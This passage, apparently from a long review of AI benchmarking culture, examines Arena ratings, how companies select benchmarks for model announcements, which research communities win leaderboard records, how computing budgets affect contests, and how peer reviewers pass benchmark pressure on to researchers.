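Raman and colleagues then looked at arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. They used the eight categories available since 2024, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They took each developer's best model and subtracted the developer's general level and the category average from its rating in each category. The remainder shows what the developer is unusually good or bad at.

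The analysis found no profile of strengths and weaknesses that all the developers shared. Shuffling the results at random among developers hardly changed the average similarity between pairs. But models from Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were better at following instructions and handling long requests.

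Some of these differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If each quarter were a coin toss, we would expect fewer than one such combination over eleven quarters. Quarters aren't independent, since a company's best model may keep its place for months, but 29 is still a lot. However, the average size of developers' specialities grew at first and has since shrunk.

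Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For each additional 10 points by which the old model had trailed the best rival in a category, the new model improved by an additional 4.8 points on average. Luck in the votes could produce part of this effect, because an unlucky model looks further behind than it is, and its replacement then seems to improve more. Correcting for this lowered the estimate only from 4.87 to 4.80 points.

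The top of the table became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the 10th-ranked model's distance from the leader fell by 53%, the 20th's by 61% and the 50th's by 66%. Some of this may only reflect a larger number of ranked models. If 100 models are spread evenly over 500 points, the 10th is about 45 points behind the leader. With 300 models over the same range, the 10th is about 15 points behind, a fall of two-thirds, even though the models as a group are no closer to the leader. The models of 2026 were, however, closer to the leader as a group than those of 2025, which is stronger evidence of catching up.

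Usage also became less concentrated among a few developers. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, publishes each model's usage. Raman and colleagues used this data to calculate the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the developers' squared shares of traffic. Four developers with a quarter of the traffic each count as 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each count as only 1.9. The effective number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter users probably like to shop around, though, so other customers may be more loyal.

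Raman and colleagues warn that none of this shows that evaluation caused the convergence. Companies could have caught up in their weak categories because customers complained, or because copying a rival's progress is easier than going beyond it.

The method also can't detect changes that all the developers share, because subtracting the average for each category removes them. If every company moved its best people from creative writing to code, the category averages would change, but the differences between companies would look the same as before. So the arena data are good evidence that the companies haven't become interchangeable, but they can't rule out that all of them are neglecting the same things.

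### 231 benchmarks in one year

Companies seem to agree very little on which benchmarks to highlight when they announce new models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model.

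A few benchmarks were nevertheless very common. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Benchmark use can look both scattered and concentrated, depending on how it is counted. Suppose ten companies each report the same two popular benchmarks, plus three that no other company uses.

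| What we count | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that only one company uses | 30 of 32, or 94% |
| Reported scores that come from the two popular benchmarks | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Companies that report both popular benchmarks | 10 of 10 |

The field looks fragmented when one counts benchmarks, but concentrated on two tests that everyone uses when one counts scores. The Gini coefficient also depends on what is counted, since including many rarely used datasets makes the popular ones look more dominant.

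Companies also need a few common tests so that customers can compare their models with others, and they gain from adding tests on which their own models do well. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies choose benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. They point out that developers even disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, and others listed it under headings such as "reasoning". These observations fit the conclusion, but readers can't tell from announcements which tests a company ran and then left out.

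The benchmarks are also less varied than their number suggests. Ten of the 15 most popular contain mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam is presented as a broad test at the frontier of human knowledge, but 41% of it is mathematics and only 9% is humanities and social science. GPQA Diamond, also popular, covers only chemistry, physics and biology. A company could switch between these tests and still reward its researchers for much the same work.

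Emphasis can also shift across the industry. During 2025, company announcements gradually focused less on mathematics, coding and general reasoning and more on agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. When companies follow one another into a new area, their work may look diverse over a year even if most of them are working on similar problems in any given month.

Companies seem to keep using a popular test after it has been criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it had checked in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in announcements came after that report. A company that drops a flawed test while its rivals keep it loses an easy comparison with them, and some readers will assume that its model did badly.

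### What would show that leaderboards are responsible

These studies describe patterns, but none compares a field that has leaderboards with a similar one that doesn't. The closure of Papers With Code in July 2025 offers a rough comparison, because some areas had relied on its tables while others had leaderboards elsewhere and lost little. If public tables concentrate research, dataset use should have spread out more in the areas that lost theirs than in the others, and perhaps narrowed again after the site's revival in May 2026. The gap lasted only about ten months, and researchers still knew which datasets were popular, so finding no change would prove little, though a clear change would be hard to explain otherwise.

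Arena's data could provide a better test of whether rankings make models' strengths more alike. Arena now has 28 categories, most of which opened after 2024. It could sort its old votes into the newer categories and calculate how models would have ranked before each category existed. If developers' models began improving faster at a skill soon after Arena started ranking it, but not at similar skills that it didn't rank, the ranking probably influenced the developers. If the models' relative strengths in that category also shrank, the ranking made the models more alike.

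Independent testers could check whether competition leads companies to highlight different benchmarks by running every company's models on the benchmarks that only one company highlighted. If a company's model came first on most of the tests that only it reports, but fourth or fifth on those that only its rivals report, that would mean companies pick the tests they win. If the rankings were about the same on both sets, the companies would probably have other reasons for their choices, such as the kinds of customers they serve.

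## Which research groups compete and which ones win

Only a few groups can afford to build a model strong enough to come first on any of these tests. Supporters of leaderboards say anyone can win on merit, because a score counts the same whoever earns it. AlexNet's three creators, for example, worked at a university. Critics say rankings mostly reward computing power and staff, and Hardt mentions the complaint that benchmarks give the big technology companies a structural advantage.

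Both sides could be right, since a contest open to anyone may still be winnable by very few. To find out, we would need to know who entered, who won and what each group spent, but leaderboards usually show only the winners and some of the entrants.

### Linking results to the people behind them

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to work out who wins. It covers about 2,000 results from Papers With Code on 25 popular benchmarks, for tasks such as image recognition, translation and Atari games, and links each result to its research paper.

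A list of papers doesn't show who is really working together, because researchers change partners and employers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore grouped researchers and institutions into communities, which can include people who have never written a paper together. They cite a standard method for finding such groups, published by Aaron Clauset, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore in 2004. It looks for the grouping with the highest value of

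quality = share of links inside groups − share expected by chance

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have all worked with one another, and so have Dara, Eli and Fay. Chen has also worked with Dara, which makes seven links. If we treat each trio as a community, six of the seven links, or 86%, are inside a community. We would expect 50% by chance, so the quality is the difference, 0.36. Putting all six people in one community would score 0, because 100% of the links would be inside it and we would expect 100% by chance. The method therefore splits them into two communities, and Ana and Ben's later results count towards the same one even if they publish separately.

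The researchers then looked for jumps, meaning results that beat every earlier result on the same benchmark. If a bird leaderboard receives scores of 86%, 84%, 90% and 89%, in that order, only the 90% is a jump over an earlier record, by four points. The researchers compared communities by how active they were, how often and how far they raised the record, and how efficiently they did so.

### What the record-setters had in common

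Communities that included both universities and companies were more likely to improve the record. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, adds that communities with a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to do so. Ott and colleagues describe the leading communities as long-term partnerships, mostly between technology companies and American or Asian universities.

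The obvious reason partnerships between companies and universities do well is that companies bring computers and data while universities bring ideas and students. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) cites another possible reason, proposed by the sociologist James Evans: companies care less about theory, which may leave their academic partners freer to try unexpected experiments. The paper also found that the most cited AI papers had authors from both big technology companies and universities. Companies may also choose to work with the best academics, who would have set records anyway.

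Communities that spanned several institutions were also more likely to set records. Part of this could come from the number of attempts, since a community that makes more entries is more likely to set a record even if its individual entries are no better. If every entry has a 5% chance of setting a record, a community with four entries has a 19% chance of setting at least one, while a community with 20 entries has a 64% chance.

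Persistent communities, which kept working on a benchmark, also did better. Experience may have helped them, but success can also lead groups to persist. Suppose 100 equally good groups each enter once, with a 20% chance of setting a record. The 20 that succeed all enter again, but only 20 of the 80 that fail do, and four of those 20 set a record on their second try. In total, 24 of the 40 groups that entered twice set a record, compared with none of the 60 that entered once.

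| | Groups | Groups with at least one record |
|---|---|---|
| Entered twice | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Entered once | 60 | 0 (0%) |

Every entry here had the same 20% chance of success, so practice helped nobody, yet persistence looks decisive. A better check would compare the success rates of first, second and third entries, separating groups that had already set a record from those that hadn't.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also examined what people did after a success, and call a new record a "watershed" for many members of the community. It could help newcomers if the winners move on to another problem, but the winners become harder to catch if they stay and the record brings them grants and new staff. According to the European Commission's summary, careers and project funding may come to depend on good scores as a benchmark becomes more influential. That would make an early win more valuable.

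### The attempts nobody sees

The study took its data from a website that relied heavily on volunteers to enter results, so some results were missing. The website may have covered well-known groups better than others, which would make those groups look more active. The researchers also chose popular benchmarks, where big companies had the most reason to compete, and they say their findings can't be extrapolated beyond that selection.

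Missing data on failed attempts is a more serious problem, because it can greatly distort comparisons. Researchers rarely publish a method that scored below the record, and companies have even less reason to.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 100 |
| Published results | 5 | 5 |
| Records | 1 | 2 |
| Records per published result | 20% | 40% |
| Records per attempt | 10% | 2% |

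On a public leaderboard, the company looks twice as successful as the university. But when all attempts are counted, the university's success rate is five times the company's, and the company won more records only because it had the resources to try so often. A leaderboard can also make the university look too successful, if its students abandon many projects without telling anyone.

The gap has probably widened since 2021. Baack and colleagues point out that company announcements now do more than research papers to establish the state of the art, and companies don't have to mention their failures in them. Records of model releases also leave out failures. Cebrian and colleagues used a catalogue that a program compiles every month from papers, company blogs and code-hosting sites. It includes organisations that released a model, but not those that tried and gave up.

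None of these sources reliably records what an attempt cost, so we can't tell whether a community of universities and companies won because of its ideas or because it had the largest computers.

### Who holds the records now

Later evidence also shows that companies win most of the time. A 2023 study of industry's role in AI, co-written by MIT researchers Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed, found that companies, working alone or with universities, held the leading result on major benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Universities could therefore have contributed to many of the winning models.

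Companies now build almost all leading models. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, they produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% the year before. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight organisations, all of them companies, that had been at or near the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba.

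However, three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI) were founded in 2023. New competitors can evidently reach the frontier quickly, which partly supports the view that rankings are open. But these three had wealthy backers from the start, so their success is weak evidence of a university laboratory's chances.

The record also moves back and forth between the leading companies. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Two companies made the index's early record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

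| Model | Company | Release | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The range for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps with those for o1 and o3, so it isn't certain that each new model was better than the last. But both companies were improving their models quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A group that needs an extra year to raise money or wait for computer time now falls more than twice as far behind as it would have at the slower rate.

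Even this record is incomplete. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* draws on Epoch AI's archive of results, and Meta appears on only nine of the paper's 20 main benchmarks. Meta is a big company, so small laboratories' results are probably missing more often.

University researchers still compete, but many now start from a company's model. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) surveyed 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Only 13.3% of the papers published that year had an author from industry, but the surveyed papers cited industry work at least three times as often as expected from that share. When a university sets a record by adjusting a model that Google or Meta trained, both sides of the argument can cite the result, because the university didn't need a huge budget but did need a company to give the model away.

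This also makes it harder to give credit fairly. If a student raises a company's model from 80% to 82%, the leaderboard lists only the 82%. It doesn't show that most of the ability came from the company, or that the student added two points for perhaps a thousandth of what the company spent.

### How far money goes in open contests

Small teams should have a better chance in contests with prizes, since many of these contests use modest datasets and an individual can enter from home. ML Contests, a website that reviews the field every year, counted more than 400 competitions in 2024, with over $22 million in prizes.

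Some contests have nevertheless begun to attract teams with very large budgets. In the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, held on Kaggle, programs solve difficult mathematics problems written for the contest. A team led by Numina, a non-profit group, won in 2024 with models trained on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A team of Nvidia employees won the next round in 2025 and reported training a model for 48 hours on 512 H100s, which would cost about $61,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

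Kaggle tried to make the contest fair by running every entry on the same hardware with the same time limit. This ruled out models too large for the machine, but it didn't limit what teams spent on training beforehand.

The ARC Prize, the contest on visual puzzles, had a similar result in 2025. About 1,450 teams entered, and two Nvidia employees won by solving 24% of the puzzles. A separate prize for the best paper went to a single researcher at Samsung for a network with only seven million parameters. The network scored far below the winner but did surprisingly well for its size. The main ranking gave the researcher little reward, so the organisers needed the paper prize to recognise the idea.

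Two contests are too few to show that the teams with the most money usually win, especially since Nvidia employs several of Kaggle's most successful competitors. They had won many contests before they had access to hundreds of chips, and might have won these two with fewer chips.

Organisers can also limit the computing and data used for training. In MineRL, a 2019 contest in which programs learned to play Minecraft, finalists had to submit their training code, and the organisers retrained each program from scratch under the same limits. A rich team could still have tried more ideas before submitting its code. Retraining also becomes expensive when each run costs thousands of dollars, and it would be impractical for the largest language models.

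### Computing power and rank

Thompson and several colleagues have estimated how much computing power matters. In 2021 they reported that, in image recognition, the computing needed had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in accuracy:

computing needed ∝ (1 / error rate)⁹

Cutting the error rate in half would then take 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing. Suppose every program on the bird leaderboard followed this rule and each team had spent $1,000 on training. The formula gives the amount the other three teams would have to spend to match Alder's error rate of 8.8%.

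| Entry | Error rate | Extra computing needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 9.1% | 1.35 times | $1,350 |
| Cedar | 13.5% | 47 times | $47,000 |
| Dogwood | 29.0% | 46,000 times | $46 million |

A modest difference in budget can decide the order of two entries that are close together, so a team just behind the leader could take first place by spending a little more. A team far behind would be foolish to rely on spending and should look for a better method. This may be why critics of leaderboards can point to rankings where the top few entries are nearly tied, while supporters can point to cases like AlexNet, where a different approach won by a wide margin.

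The formula is a rough summary of many published models, and some of the improvement it links to computing power may have other causes. Groups with large computers also tend to have more researchers, better data and engineers who know how to split training across hundreds of chips.

Better methods can also make up for a lack of computing power. OpenAI researchers found that training a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. When researchers publish such improvements, small groups can match older results on smaller budgets. But large companies can use the same improvements, so everyone's score may rise without changing the ranking.

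Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared language models after giving them all the same training for the test tasks. The results suggest that a developer's computing budget matters more than its special methods, though the models were fairly small and came from developers who already knew many of the same techniques.

Public money does little to close the gap. MIT Sloan points out that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, as much as US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021. In May 2023 the US government announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, less than a tenth as much. Ahmed also worries that as companies set more of the benchmarks, academics will increasingly follow their research agenda. Universities, which already have less money, may then also have to compete on problems that suit companies.

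### A fair test of open entry

To find out whether anyone can win on merit, an organiser would have to register teams before they start and record every attempt, including abandoned ones. Each record would need to include the computing used, the number of people and their hours, and any model or private data the team began with. Teams could send these records to a neutral party to keep them from rivals. The organiser could then compare groups with similar resources, or measure how often a small team beats one with ten times as much.

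A comparison of this kind still couldn't separate money from talent, because talented people attract money. An organiser could separate the two by recruiting 200 small teams and giving a large computing grant to half of them, chosen at random. Success should mean reaching a fixed score rather than the top ten, since one team can only enter the top ten by displacing another. If 25% of the teams with grants reached the score and only 10% of the others did, the difference would be too large to put down to chance, and computing power would explain much of the small teams' disadvantage. If both groups did about equally well but far worse than the big companies, the companies' advantage would more likely come from their staff, data or experience.

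With grants of $10,000 a team, the experiment would cost $1 million in computing and could test whether small teams can win an ordinary Kaggle contest. It couldn't test whether they could build a leading language model, which might take as much money per team as a large company spends.

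## How individual researchers use and respond to leaderboards

Most researchers will never build a leading language model, but they must choose which models to use in their work and which to compare it with. Interviews and surveys suggest that leaderboards have little direct influence on which models researchers pick as tools, but strongly influence language researchers' views of what they must do to get published. Researchers may choose a model on other grounds and cite a ranking afterwards because readers expect one.

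### Choosing a model to work with

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two had recently finished their doctorates. Three worked on language, two on human-computer interaction (how people use computers), two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area. The researchers recruited them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and participants' own contacts.

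Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on other people's advice when choosing a language model. One language researcher estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. Most participants also tried models themselves, and five considered the cost. Only three used leaderboards to narrow down the options. Once participants found a model that was good enough, they tended to keep it for later projects, regardless of changes in its rank.

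Leaderboards could indirectly influence researchers who don't check them. If one member of a ten-person laboratory recommends the top model on a leaderboard and the other nine adopt it, those nine can truthfully say they followed a colleague's advice, even though all ten use the model because of its ranking. An interviewer would have to ask the colleague too, to find out how the model was chosen.

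The "paradox" in the title refers to the paper's claim that all eight participants distrust leaderboards but still use them as a rough guide. This claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The paper's count of interview themes also lists only six participants as both doubting leaderboards and using them.

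The interviews may have produced some of the distrust. The interviewer showed participants examples of arena and static leaderboards. The interview guide also included questions about vote manipulation and, for anyone who didn't already know, an explanation of how small changes in the data can reorder a ranking. People who learn about leaderboards and their faults in the same conversation will probably express doubts, but those doubts can't have affected their earlier choices. The paradox may therefore describe only about three people. All eight participants preferred arenas to static leaderboards, but for some this must have been a first impression.

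All three language researchers said that conference and journal reviewers expect comparisons with the state of the art. The privacy and human-computer interaction researchers reported no such pressure. One said that papers on human-computer interaction can use models that aren't the newest. In privacy research, reviewers care more about formal proofs.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. They found a contrast between research and other work. One team leader said that an academic paper has to beat the benchmark to get published, while a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Across all three groups, a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it accepted.

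### A norm that most people dislike

NLP researchers seem to follow this norm without much enthusiasm. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asking whether they agreed with various controversial statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

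| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on making models bigger | 72% | 58% |
| Language researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but think the others accept it. The norm can then persist with little real support, because everyone adapts to opinions that few people hold. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because it seems unlikely to get past reviewers.

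A hypothetical example shows how much the 23-point gap could matter. Suppose three reviewers judge each paper, and anyone who doesn't think the field focuses too much on benchmarks insists on a record score. An author who believes that 35% of colleagues are like this will expect at least one such reviewer 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³). With the true figure of 12%, the chance is 32%. Publishing the survey should therefore make authors more willing to submit papers without record scores, but a one in three chance of such a reviewer may still keep a student chasing records.

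Pluralistic ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the average respondent already expected a clear majority to agree. Language researchers knew the norm was unpopular and followed it anyway. They may have had good reason, since a student who stops chasing records while others continue could lose a publication without changing the norm. Some respondents may also have been thinking of other people's benchmark papers rather than their own.

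The gap may come partly from how people guess. Respondents chose from five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each answer as the middle of its range. Even if everyone had correctly chosen "80–100%", the average prediction would have been 90%, and almost any mistake would have lowered it. In all four rows of the table, the average prediction is closer to 50% than the true figure is. But an author who wrongly thinks that half the field likes the focus on benchmarks will act on that belief, whatever caused the mistake.

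The survey's sample covered only about 5% of the people who qualified. It had too many Americans and too few Asian researchers, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where critics of the field may be especially active. The survey also left out anyone who had stopped publishing in these venues, including people who left because they disliked the competition.

Researchers can think that the field focuses too much on benchmarks and still want to keep them. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. Nearly all found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still considered them necessary. Some missed the days when funders backed riskier ideas. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't work.

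### How reviewers pass the pressure on

The researchers who complain about benchmarks in surveys also review one another's papers, so some of them must be making the demands they dislike. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) blame the task that conferences give reviewers. Reviewers have a few hours, usually unpaid, to help select roughly the best quarter of the submissions. They may have to weigh an original but incomplete paper against a thorough but narrow one, and there is no correct way to do that. So they use shortcuts, and one of the easiest is to check whether the paper beats the state of the art.

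This shortcut penalises work that makes a model cheaper or easier to understand without making it more accurate. It also keeps authors on what Rogers and Augenstein call a "hamster wheel", because a stronger model may come out before they submit and make their comparison out of date. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that a typical paper has to gain another 2% and "get the boldface black entry on the table". They conclude that better benchmark scores are the only results that language researchers don't have to justify to reviewers.

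Warnings haven't fully stopped reviewers from taking these shortcuts. The organisers of EMNLP 2020 warned against most of them, and the main reviewing system for language conferences added similar warnings to its guidelines in 2021. Yet *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that such shortcuts made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023, another leading language conference. That figure combines many different shortcuts, so it doesn't show how often reviewers insisted on a record. In 500 review excerpts that experts labelled for the paper, the most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason.

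Reviewers sometimes ask for experiments that researchers can't afford. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 natural language processing (NLP) researchers, 30.1% of whom had received such a request in the previous three years. About two-thirds of those who judged such a request thought it unjustified, though authors aren't neutral judges of their own reviews. Of all respondents, 83.7% wanted reviewers to be required to explain why more experiments were needed. Requests for expensive experiments can give researchers with more computing power an advantage in getting published.

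### Whether a record helps a paper get in

None of this proves that claiming a record helps a paper get accepted. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind such claims, finds that most comparisons between top models lack the statistical support that "state of the art" implies, and calls the phrase "a marketing term rather than a precise scientific claim". But nobody can tell whether the phrase sways reviewers without looking at rejected papers too.

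Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, trained a program to predict which of the 427 submissions to ICLR 2017 had been accepted, using simple features such as the length of the title and the number of equations. It was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing "rejected". Removing one feature, whether the abstract contained the phrase "state of the art", lowered the program's accuracy by 3.5 points, one of the larger drops for any feature.

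This is only weak evidence that reviewers reward the claim. The researchers set aside only about a twentieth of the papers for testing, so the drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The drop also shows only that the phrase helped predict reviewers' decisions, which could be because it was more common in rejected papers. Even if accepted papers used the phrase more, reviewers might have been responding to good work that also happened to set a record.

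Kang and colleagues also examined 275 reviews from ACL 2017. Reviewers' overall recommendations correlated at 0.59 with their scores for the amount of work in a paper, but at only 0.15 with their scores for the quality of its comparison with earlier work. That fits the complaints about extra experiments better than the complaints about records. However, authors and reviewers had volunteered these reviews, and a paper can include a careful comparison with earlier work even if its own results are worse.

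Most people who use a benchmark's data don't set records. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited benchmark datasets and found new state-of-the-art results in only 14. The pressure that language researchers describe may therefore be mostly to run the comparison, which is much less demanding than having to win it.

### Ways out of the race

One of the language researchers in the Waterloo interviews looked for areas that leaderboards cover badly, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". This approach avoids competing with companies that have far more computing power, but it can make a paper harder to publish. Rogers and Augenstein point out that reviewers have more trouble judging a completely new idea than a paper with clear predecessors and a table of scores, and may use a common shortcut to reject the new idea.

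Others wait until the competition for high scores slows down. Gururaja and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with an important new method. Researchers first apply it to one task after another, which is fairly easy and almost certain to raise some scores. When the easy gains run out, more of them study why the method fails, whether it is biased or how to make it more efficient. Many of the researchers interviewed found this later work more interesting and looked down on what they called "pushing numbers".

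Some of the researchers had still done leaderboard work early in their careers, in case their riskier projects failed. One mid-career researcher no longer wanted to work on raising scores and said, "I'll let the grad students do that." Another joked that their leaderboard papers would top a list of their work sorted by citations. If these cases are typical, the researchers who most need publications do most of the leaderboard work, and those who have already benefited from it are free to stop. The short-term outlook Campolo attributes to benchmarks would then be partly due to career stage.

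Conferences can also create ways to publish work that doesn't compete for the top of a leaderboard. Nearly 90% of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed said they would consider submitting work to a separate track for efficient methods, and EMNLP opened one in 2022. In 2020, EMNLP had also started Findings, a second-tier publication for solid work on less fashionable subjects. Findings accepted an additional 15.5% of submissions, including Rogers and Augenstein's paper. Rogers and Augenstein still worried that reviewers would relegate unfashionable work to Findings and that hiring committees would always count it for less.

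Finally, some researchers leave the field. One industry researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that it was hard to publish papers "that have ideas in them" at the main natural language processing conferences. Another participant knew linguists who had left because the field's focus on machine learning alienated them. Nobody has counted how many people left because of benchmarks, and those who did no longer influence the leaderboards or the reviews.

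### What surveys and review records could show

A larger survey could measure how common the Waterloo participants' habits are. Even if those eight people had been a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share from 47% to nearly 100%. A random sample of 400 would reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points either way. Before mentioning leaderboards, the survey should ask people how they chose the model for their last project. It should then ask the colleagues who advised them where their information came from. It should also include people who have stopped publishing in the field.

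Peer review data could help test whether reviewers favor papers that set a new record on a benchmark. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) assembled reviews, authors' replies and decisions for 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, to study factors such as how quickly authors replied to reviewers. Researchers could use the same data to compare papers that beat the previous best score by 0.2 points or less with papers that fell short by no more than that. A difference this small is often luck, so the two groups should be about equally good. If, for example, the conference accepted 45% of 300 papers just above the previous best and only 30% of 300 just below it, reviewers were probably rewarding the record itself.

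Papers just above and just below the old record would not be comparable if authors tuned their methods until they beat it, or never submitted papers that fell short. There would then be suspiciously many papers just above the record and few just below it, which would be good evidence that authors feel they have to beat it.

Conferences could also test whether reviewers' habits add to the pressure for record scores. Rogers and Augenstein complain that organisers change several reviewing rules at once each year and never check which ones worked. An organiser could randomly choose half of the submissions and require their reviewers to justify any request for a higher benchmark score or another comparison. If those reviewers made fewer such requests and accepted more papers without record scores, the pressure would have come partly from habit, and a conference could reduce it without changing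 any leaderboard.
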